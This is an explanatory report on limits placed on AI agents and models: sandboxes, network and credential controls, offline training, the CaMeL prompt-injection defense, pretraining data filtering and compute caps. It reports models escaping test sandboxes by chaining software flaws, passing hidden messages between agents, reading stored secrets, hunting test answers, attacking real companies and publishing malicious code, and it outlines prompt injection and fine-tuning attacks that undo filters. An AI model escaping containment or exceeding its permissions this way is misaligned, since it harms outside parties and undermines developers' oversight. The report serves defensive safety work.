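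Instructions can make attacks rarer, but they don't rule them out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into another company's computers during a test in July. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. But developers run huge numbers of these tests. If these measures cut the rate of attacks from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000, a series of 100,000 runs would still include about ten attacks.

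### The layers, from code to running time

Agents write and run programs, so the first layer of limits is on where that code runs. A container, the lightest common kind of sandbox, restricts what a program can see, but it shares the operating system's kernel with everything else on the machine. The kernel controls access to files, memory and network connections, so a flaw in it can let the code out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, which leaves fewer shared parts to attack, and a separate physical computer leaves fewer still. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also requires isolation for software that only processes a model's output. A file made by a model could exploit a flaw in the program that opens it.

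The next layer controls which other machines the code can contact. The safest default is to block every connection except those the developer lists. The model usually runs on separate servers, so an agent's sandbox needs at least a connection to those. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends allowing only this connection. Each further exception adds to what the developer has to secure, because the sandbox is only as isolated as the services it may contact. Developers can also cap the data leaving through a connection, as they do to protect model weights.

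Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that prove a request comes from someone with permission. Under least privilege, a key should open one mailbox rather than all of them, allow only reading where that is enough, and expire when the task ends. A program outside the sandbox can hold the key for the agent, check each request, and add the key before passing the request on. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep the keys to its models out of the sandbox in this way.

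In July, the agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer can't control all the credentials a model might find. One of the agents found some that users of Hugging Face, the company the models broke into, had left exposed on the internet.

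A bank or payment provider can enforce limits on spending, such as a cap or a list of approved recipients. A cap on each task needs a second cap on the total, since 1,000 simultaneous tasks with $50 each can spend $50,000. Besides preventing financial loss, a spending limit restricts what else the model can obtain, such as a phone number or a rented computer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways to get the money to buy one. All of them failed, but the model then found a way to open an account for free.

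The last layer is a limit on the minutes or steps an agent can run, which prevents a stuck agent from trying increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI reports that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove most of the July incident, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they went on. But limiting each run achieves little if the agent's work remains available afterwards. OpenAI's agents left notes that other agents found, so one could continue where another had stopped. A developer therefore also has to clear the agent's environment between tasks.

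Staff also need to be able to stop a run early. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), describes a second OpenAI incident, in September, in which a training job continued for about two and a half hours after staff began investigating an alert. By November, the company had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, a measure described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

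### Training on a stored copy of the web

Pretraining uses text the developer has already collected, so the model needs no internet connection. During reinforcement learning, however, the model practices tasks such as finding a fact online or filling in a form. If it does this on the live web, a partly trained model is acting on real websites. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

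OpenAI now trains models to search and browse the web in what it calls an offline world, where they can learn without contacting any real site. The company saves and indexes web pages in advance. When a model searches, it gets results from this index, and when it follows a link, it gets the saved page. 林 reports that the models also practice using web applications there.

Developers have other reasons to train offline. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a project that builds artificial websites for training agents, notes that live pages change, dates pass, and sites block automated visitors, so conditions differ from run to run. With a fixed copy, developers can repeat a task exactly and see whether the model has improved. Microsoft considers live training impossible for email and banking, because each attempt would change a real account that nobody could reset for the next one.

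A saved copy gets out of date and contains only the pages somebody chose to save. A saved order form also does nothing when the model presses the button, so teaching a model to use it requires building a working imitation of the shop behind it. The training system isn't completely cut off from the outside either. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation infeasible for now because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections. The models have no permission to use these connections, but the cables and the software that controls them are still there.

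### Agents that read text from strangers

An AI agent often has to read text written by people its user has no reason to trust. An attacker could add a line to an invoice telling any AI that reads it to send the customer list to a certain address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text and may follow commands in either. Developers can train models to resist injected commands but cannot guarantee that a model will never follow one.

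Some designs limit what can happen when a model is fooled. The simplest lets the model choose only from a fixed menu of actions, such as "file" or "ask an employee". A forged invoice can then make the model choose the wrong action, but not one outside the menu. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a more flexible design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

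Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill if it is under $200. The first model sees this request but never the bill. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and the account number, and pays if the amount is under $200. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. The second model reads the bill and extracts the two numbers, but it has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the bill cannot make it send anything. Someone who forges a bill cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without seeing the bill.

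The forger could still change the account number. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Before every action, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. If the policy allows payments only to accounts on the firm's supplier list, an account number found only in an email fails the check, and the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user, even if neither model notices the fraud.

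Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for a system with no such defense, and used nearly three times as much input and output text. Some of the lost tasks had next steps that depended on what was in a document. For example, if a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email, nobody can write the full program before reading that email.

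CaMeL also does not stop a forger from making the second model report a false amount or write a misleading summary. Somebody has to write the policies, and users who are asked for approval too often may start clicking yes without reading. The design assumes that the danger comes from strangers' text. If the first model behaved badly, it could write a harmful program, and only the policies could block it.

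### Two ways the limits failed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in July 2026 that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Only OpenAI's case involved a model defeating a working barrier.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into real systems, belonging to three organizations. In these tests, built by an outside partner, the models had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the connection open. Neither company knew until Anthropic's review. By September, Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts and counted four cases, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts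 to find four models*.

Any model that could use a network could have got past this limit, because the sandbox's connection to the outside was open. In the first three cases, three different Claude models did so and attacked real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Somebody needed to check before the test whether the sandbox could reach an outside address, because a better forecast of the models' abilities would not have closed the connection.

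The models' propensities affected what happened next. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The newest of the three, an internal research model, had already broken in when it concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three cases that it did not set up as an experiment. The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access."

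OpenAI's sandbox was closed, and the company had tested and validated it. Its models got out by combining several previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios reports that OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named by mid-August.

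The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The sandbox's designers intended the agents to work separately, but the agents found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. The sandbox therefore had to withstand their combined efforts.

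The most likely explanation is that the barrier had held because earlier models could not find or combine the flaws. OpenAI's timeline of unintended communication and internet access begins in May 2026, the month it started training a new group of research models, one of which later drove the July incident. OpenAI says its models are now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several systems. But it does not compare them with older models in the same sandbox, so it is hard to separate the effect of greater skill from the effects of longer reasoning, unsolvable tasks and shared notes. All of these made the attack stronger against a sandbox that stayed fixed.

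The September incident partly fits both causes. On September 20, a research agent looking for information about a person sent a question to an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering. The filter was set up incorrectly, as in Anthropic's cases, but the agent still had to find the gap. OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening its isolation. A developer may therefore miss a setup error until a model is good enough at finding such errors.

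In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so there was no network limit to fail. According to Anthropic, the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

### The pauses and the new rules

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company stopped again after the September incident and resumed training on October 1.

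OpenAI's new rules add protections at several layers. Code that a model writes must run in a stronger sandbox. The company designed its networks so that breaking into one job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, meaning permissions that a person or program holds all the time instead of only when a task needs them. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to all cybersecurity work.

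Several barriers between a model and the internet protect much better than one if the model is weak. Suppose there are three barriers, and a weak model has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each. If the barriers fail independently, its chance of getting through all three is one in a million. For a stronger model with a 1 in 2 chance at each barrier, it is one in eight. Each added barrier lowers the chance that a model gets through, but a more capable model may be better at getting past all of them.

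OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defenses to find the remaining weaknesses. 林 reports that the models worked on an isolated copy of the research systems, with access to the source code, the settings and information about possible flaws. Some tests assumed that an agent had already taken over its host machine, to see whether the surrounding network would still contain it. The models found real vulnerabilities. According to Kitson, some models escaped from virtual machines, and others passed messages between machines that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities and sent repairs to several widely used open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It acknowledges that future models may discover weaknesses that today's models missed.

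Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment, when it needed several. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each test. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the test can be solved. Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal tests and found other misconfigured sandboxes whose flaws models had used, though none led to a break-in to outside systems. Before the summer, it had already set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

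### Useful products need access

These limits slow research and cost money. OpenAI says the August changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that was before it took the live internet out of training. The commercial cost could be greater still, because customers pay for agents that can browse the web, answer email and buy things, and an agent that can do none of these can only answer questions. Qué!'s *OpenAI entrena ya sus modelos frontera sin internet* (2026), a Spanish report on the decision, objects that isolation solves the problem for training but not for the product.

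Developers can reply that the limits could be strictest during training and testing, when the model is least understood, may lack its final safety training, and has no customers who need it to send real emails. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to bypass restrictions if doing so earns it a better score. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced its July model. OpenAI now has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release.

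A customer can later loosen the limits without removing them, for example by letting an agent read the live web but not log in, or prepare a purchase but not complete it. Search Engine Roundtable reports that some ChatGPT workspaces can already choose a web search that uses stored pages instead of the live internet. The seven percentage points lost with CaMeL are a small sacrifice for a firm whose agent handles payments, though perhaps not for someone who only wants a restaurant recommendation. Developers can also limit who may use a model.

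A model trained and tested on stored web pages may first encounter the live internet after deployment, and it could behave differently there. Anthropic recognizes this difficulty and wants developers to discuss how to weigh realistic tests against the risk of giving unreleased models internet access. A developer can impose strict limits without knowing what the model can do or how it behaves, but deciding to loosen them requires some judgment of both, which comes mainly from testing. The unpredictability argument therefore does hold for this later step.

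### What a developer has to know in advance

Developers can install these limits before training, when it is much easier. OpenAI had to pause work in progress to move it to a safer environment, which delayed some projects for weeks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers can describe the sandbox, the permitted connections and the keys in this documentation without waiting for the model's test results.

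The specification lists resources and actions, such as a network, a mailbox or a payment, and does not need to list hazards. CaMeL's policies require somewhat more foresight, because whoever writes them has to decide which movements of data or money would be unacceptable. That decision requires knowledge of the firm's business rather than of the model.

The safeguard gets weaker as models become more capable, because most of the barriers are software. The July incident and OpenAI's later tests demonstrate that a strong model can get through software that its developer believed to be secure. But even a strong model can't use a connection that doesn't exist, and a bank's spending cap is also hard for an agent to change from inside its sandbox. A developer who knows that the next model will be more capable, but not in what way, therefore already has a reason to prefer physical separation where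 the work allows it.

A developer mainly needs to understand the task to choose permissions. Choosing how strong the barriers should be is harder because it depends on how good the model will be at breaking them. OpenAI partly relies on its capability ratings for this, but a rating can come too late. In July, OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical, so a rule requiring the strongest isolation only for Critical models would not have applied to the models that escaped. OpenAI's current rules would have applied to those models because the rules cover all cybersecurity work, whatever the model's rating.

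## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers try to keep a model from learning things like how to make a nerve agent by removing hazardous documents from the text before pretraining. If this works, any copy of the weights also lacks that knowledge. By contrast, a developer can limit a model's connections only on computers the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads those of an open-weight model, can connect the model to anything and fine-tune away its refusals.

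Developers could also train the model on everything and then make it forget the dangerous parts, which researchers call unlearning. This has worked badly so far because the extra training mostly suppresses the knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public study of filtering, notes that attackers can consistently undo existing unlearning methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights).

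Developers already filter their training data for other reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, lists the removal of duplicates, personal details and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading companies had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

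### From a hazard to a filtered data set

The developer first has to choose a hazard. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, chose biological weapons. Real weapons instructions would be dangerous to handle, so they instead used related facts about viruses, genetics and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves. Other researchers had already published a test of these facts, WMDP-Bio, and a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

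The next step is to compile a list of terms. A language model read 15,231 of the papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained, such as the names of virus groups and laboratory techniques. Software then searched every training document for these terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. The search takes little enough computation to run on a huge collection. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same project, reports that there were over 400 million documents and that about 90 percent passed.

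A list of terms can't distinguish a laboratory protocol from a news story about an outbreak. On one varied set of test documents, the list flagged 98 percent of the target material, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were on target. A second program, called a classifier, can therefore read the flagged documents and estimate the probability that each is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model for this on about 198,000 labeled examples. Most of their original hazardous examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognize the same facts in other forms.

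Finally, the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold and trains the model as usual. To keep the amount of text the same, it can repeat some of the remaining documents or add new ones. For part of this replacement text, O'Brien and colleagues used flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still see about as much science. Building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

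### What a good filter misses

Even a very accurate filter leaves a lot behind when the collection is large. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let T be the total number of tokens, H the number of hazardous ones, c the share of these that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless tokens that it removes by mistake. Then

hazardous tokens left = H × (1 − c)

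harmless tokens lost = (T − H) × f

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 percent of them, or 10 billion, are hazardous. A filter that catches 99 percent of the hazardous tokens leaves 100 million. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless tokens, it discards about 500 billion of them, or roughly 50 for every hazardous one.

A classifier that checks the flagged text can restore most of the harmless text. If it clears 90 percent of the false alarms, the loss of harmless text falls to 50 billion tokens. But if it also clears 1 percent of the hazardous text, the amount left in the training data almost doubles, to 199 million tokens. The developer can adjust the classifier's threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other.

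Filtering is best at removing obscure facts, because a fact that appears in many documents is more likely to survive in one the filter misses. If the filter misses each document independently with a probability of 1 percent, a fact in n documents survives with probability 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10 percent for a fact in 10 documents and 63 percent for a fact in 100. A fact in 1,000 documents almost certainly survives, in about ten of them. Widely copied facts are less important to remove, however, because people can usually find them without a model's help. Real filters also don't miss documents at random. A filter based on a list of English terms may miss every copy of a fact in another language.

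### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the main collection and 9.4 percent of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. For the "weak filter" model, they filtered the main collection in the same way but kept flagged documents in the smaller set if the classifier cleared them, which reduced the share removed from that set to 5 percent.

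A model can beat guessing on the original WMDP-Bio test without knowing any biology, because choosing the longest of the four answers to each question scores 46 percent. To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options together, and measured the probability it gave each answer separately. Guessing scores about 25 percent on both new versions.

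| Training data | Biology stand-in, multiple choice | Biology stand-in, answers scored separately | MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the answers were scored separately, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may come from skill at taking tests rather than knowledge of biology. The strong filter lowered the general scores slightly and the weak filter did not, though neither model was very capable to begin with.

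The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. For comparison, they used circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored much of the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but it did not restore what the filtered models lacked, because the articles did not contain those facts.

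*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even an attack of 10,000 steps still costs only about $50 in rented chip time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and they expect finding good text to train on to be harder. The WMDP data sets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they removed.

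An easier way around the filter is to supply the missing information in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, then gave the filtered models each question with the relevant abstract. The models answered well because they could still read and use facts that had been filtered out of their training data. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

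An agent with a search tool can find hazardous text that was left out of its training data, so filtering works better when the developer also cuts off web search. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when it retrieves such text, because its user could have searched too. That argument is less convincing for users without scientific training, because they may find the right paper but not understand it, and a model that can explain it would still help them.

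### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025 Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues), a similar test covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting hazardous documents. The most accurate was to give a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written description of what to flag. That was too expensive for the whole collection, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples, which was nearly as accurate.

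They also tried having the large model review what the small one had flagged. To their surprise, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, probably because they had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages. A developer therefore cannot rely on a classifier's accuracy score alone and has to train at least a small model on the filtered data to check whether the filtering worked.

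Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction because the advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance did not drop significantly on general knowledge, code, prose or harmless science. The filter worked, but the unfiltered model had so little of the relevant knowledge that the experiment is only weak evidence of how much a filter would remove from a leading model.

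### Filtering words instead of documents

A document can be harmless as a whole and still contain a few hazardous sentences. Deleting it also removes a lot of good text, but the model may learn from those sentences if the developer keeps it. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from scraps quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried to filter single tokens. Their classifier looks at the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. In one version, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

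They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous material and wanted to preserve knowledge of neighboring subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

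These results depend on good labels. Rathi and Radford added errors to their classifier's output and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more harmless knowledge.

They also tested whether a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject can recognize it well enough to refuse. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with blanked-out tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. But the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

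*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering out material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models with up to 5 billion weights. Filtering achieved little when half of the training data had no labels and the developer had to treat it as harmless. The filtered models then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training.

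Roland and colleagues propose an alternative that works better when labels are missing. They add a small module to the network for each hazardous subject and direct much of the learning from labeled documents into it. Similar documents without labels then seem to affect mostly the same module. When the researchers switched the modules off, the 85 percent fell to 60 percent. The developer can give most users a version without the modules and trusted users a version with them, both from one training run. But the complete weights still contain the hazardous knowledge, so someone who stole them would get much more of it than from a model trained with ordinary filtering.

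### Viruses left out of biological models

Filtering training data is already common for models that work with genes and proteins instead of human language. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned to predict the next letter in DNA. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They did not want to release a model that could help someone design a virus that infects humans. This filter is simpler to specify than one for text because databases record which organism a sequence comes from.

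The omission weakened Evo 2's ability to predict the DNA sequences of human viruses. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily someone could restore this ability by fine-tuning a version with 7 billion weights on 110 viruses that infect people. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters left to choose from at each position. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On viruses the model had not been trained on, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55, but this was not clearly better than the 3.73 of a version fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria. The model also became somewhat better at predicting which mutations help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, scoring 0.59 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a specialized tool scores 0.8.

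Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that how well fine-tuning restores a filtered model's abilities depends on how closely the viruses in the new data are related to the ones being predicted. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip, Evo 2 could predict a virus species absent from all its training data about as well as the harmless DNA from its original training, as long as the new data included other species of the same genus. Fine-tuning on other genera helped much less. In one virus family, perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20 percent, and in another it did not fall significantly. With about 29 hours on one chip, the researchers brought Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects close to those of an unfiltered model.

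Wei and colleagues also found useful information about viruses in Evo 2's internal calculations before any fine-tuning. A simple statistical method applied to these calculations could predict the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained without a filter. Evo 2 had apparently learned general patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses.

Neither group could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, those trained without viral data improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

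Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost none came from the influenza family. A developer who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that the filter had removed knowledge of influenza. Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance on their main measures for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

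The data for this attack is already public and labeled, which removes the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues were counting on. Attackers also need less skill than before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can now help people remove such safeguards from open biological models, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or the most dangerous data.

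### Hazards of knowledge and hazards of skill

Some dangerous abilities depend on particular facts, and others grow out of general skills. Making a nerve agent requires precise information that appears in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove much of it without harming the rest of the model. Mythos Preview's hacking ability, by contrast, grew out of general improvements in programming and reasoning. These are among the main things customers pay for, so no developer will remove programming from the training data to prevent hacking. A filter could remove hacking guides, but a model that can work out why a program crashes would still have much of the skill needed to hack.

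The cybersecurity filter that Roland and colleagues tested shows how limited this approach is. They removed cybersecurity research papers from the training data, then measured how well the models predicted the text of such papers. A model could do badly on that measure and still find flaws in software. They acknowledge that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

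Filtering also seems to work poorly on propensities. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered ones, and other studies found that they were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, and that it may need some examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it.

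It is uncertain how much filtering could do about a model that deceives its developers. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out research papers that describe how an AI could sabotage or mislead the people overseeing it. If filtering limits what a model knows more than how it tends to behave, this might keep the model from knowing how a particular monitoring system works, but would do less about any inclination to get around that system.

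Somebody also has to identify a danger before anyone can build a filter for it. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from papers that experts had already picked out as connected to biological weapons. For a danger nobody has thought of, there are no papers to start from and no examples to train a classifier on.

However, the hazards that depend most on knowledge are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a short list that people knew long before language models existed. Black and colleagues describe how the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left sequences from the Select Agents and Toxins List, an existing US list of dangerous pathogens and poisons, out of its training data. The developers only had to decide that an openly available model should contain less information about the items on the list, without predicting what it would be able to do.

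Developers can also filter broadly to make up for some of what they can't predict. If they remove data on all viruses, they don't have to guess which one will cause the next pandemic. In the protein experiments, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out only 4.8 percent of the database and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The main drawback is for people who need a model for work on viruses. Black and colleagues note that these include vaccine designers, who have to work especially fast during an epidemic.

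### Looking it up or working it out

A capable model might also work out a missing fact from the science the developer left in. Signals in Evo 2's internal calculations suggest that a model can learn a good deal about viruses without seeing any that infect people. But when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, performance on the others hardly changed, which suggests that the models learned each family largely from its own sequences.

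So far, filtering has become more effective as models have grown. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn what is specific to a subject, which requires documents about it.

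However, these comparisons are all with unfiltered models of the same size. The filtered models also improved with size, only more slowly, so a large enough one could still reach a dangerous level. The largest model in any of these three studies had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and none was tested on working through a hard problem at length. Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful it finds with a search tool.

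They argue that filtering would be useful even then. A model that has to work out an answer instead of remembering it will probably write down long chains of reasoning, which give a monitoring program more to detect. This helps only while the developer runs the model, since someone with a stolen or downloaded copy can leave the monitor out.

### Which foresight filtering requires

Developers have to filter data before training. If they discover dangerous knowledge in a finished model, they can only suppress it, which attackers can easily undo, or train a new model from scratch. Developers who wait for test results therefore can't use filtering to protect the model being tested. This is a strong reason to take precautions before test results are available, at least against known hazards.

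To decide what to leave out, the developer needs to foresee which knowledge would be dangerous if misused, but not whether the model would have learned it or what the model would do with it.

Larger filtered models have fallen further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the missing subjects, and restoring the protein models took more resources as they grew. But a more capable model is better at using a document that someone puts in its prompt, and may be better at reasoning its way to a missing fact. Nobody has yet published a test that would settle whether filtering becomes more or less effective in models much larger than those in the experiments.

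How strict the filter is depends mainly on the classifier's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues made one version of their data by removing any flagged document that the classifier gave even a 1 percent chance of being hazardous. In another version they required a 50 percent chance, which removed less than 1 percent of the main collection. A developer can choose between thresholds by training small models on each version of the data and measuring what they lose. Deciding whether the loss is worthwhile also requires a rough idea of how capable the full model will be, because a weak model's help with virology would matter little to anyone.

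A developer who is unsure how much to filter can more easily correct a filter that is too strict than one that is too loose. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could add removed material back later at a reasonable cost, without training from scratch. A developer who filtered too little has no comparably reliable way to remove the knowledge from the model.

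## Capping the compute used in training

Models trained with less compute predict text less accurately and are generally less capable. Capping training compute therefore limits all of a model's skills, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas filtering the training data removes only the subjects the filter's designer has named.

A compute limit can be a cap, which forbids training a model with more than a stated number of FLOP, or a threshold, which allows the training but imposes duties such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangers. The EU and some American states have written thresholds into law, while caps are still only proposals.

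### Estimating compute before training

Training takes about six operations per weight per token because a network does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each weight to process a token, and calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

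The developer chooses the number of weights and the number of training tokens before training starts. Some networks use only part of their weights for each token, and only those weights count toward the compute. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

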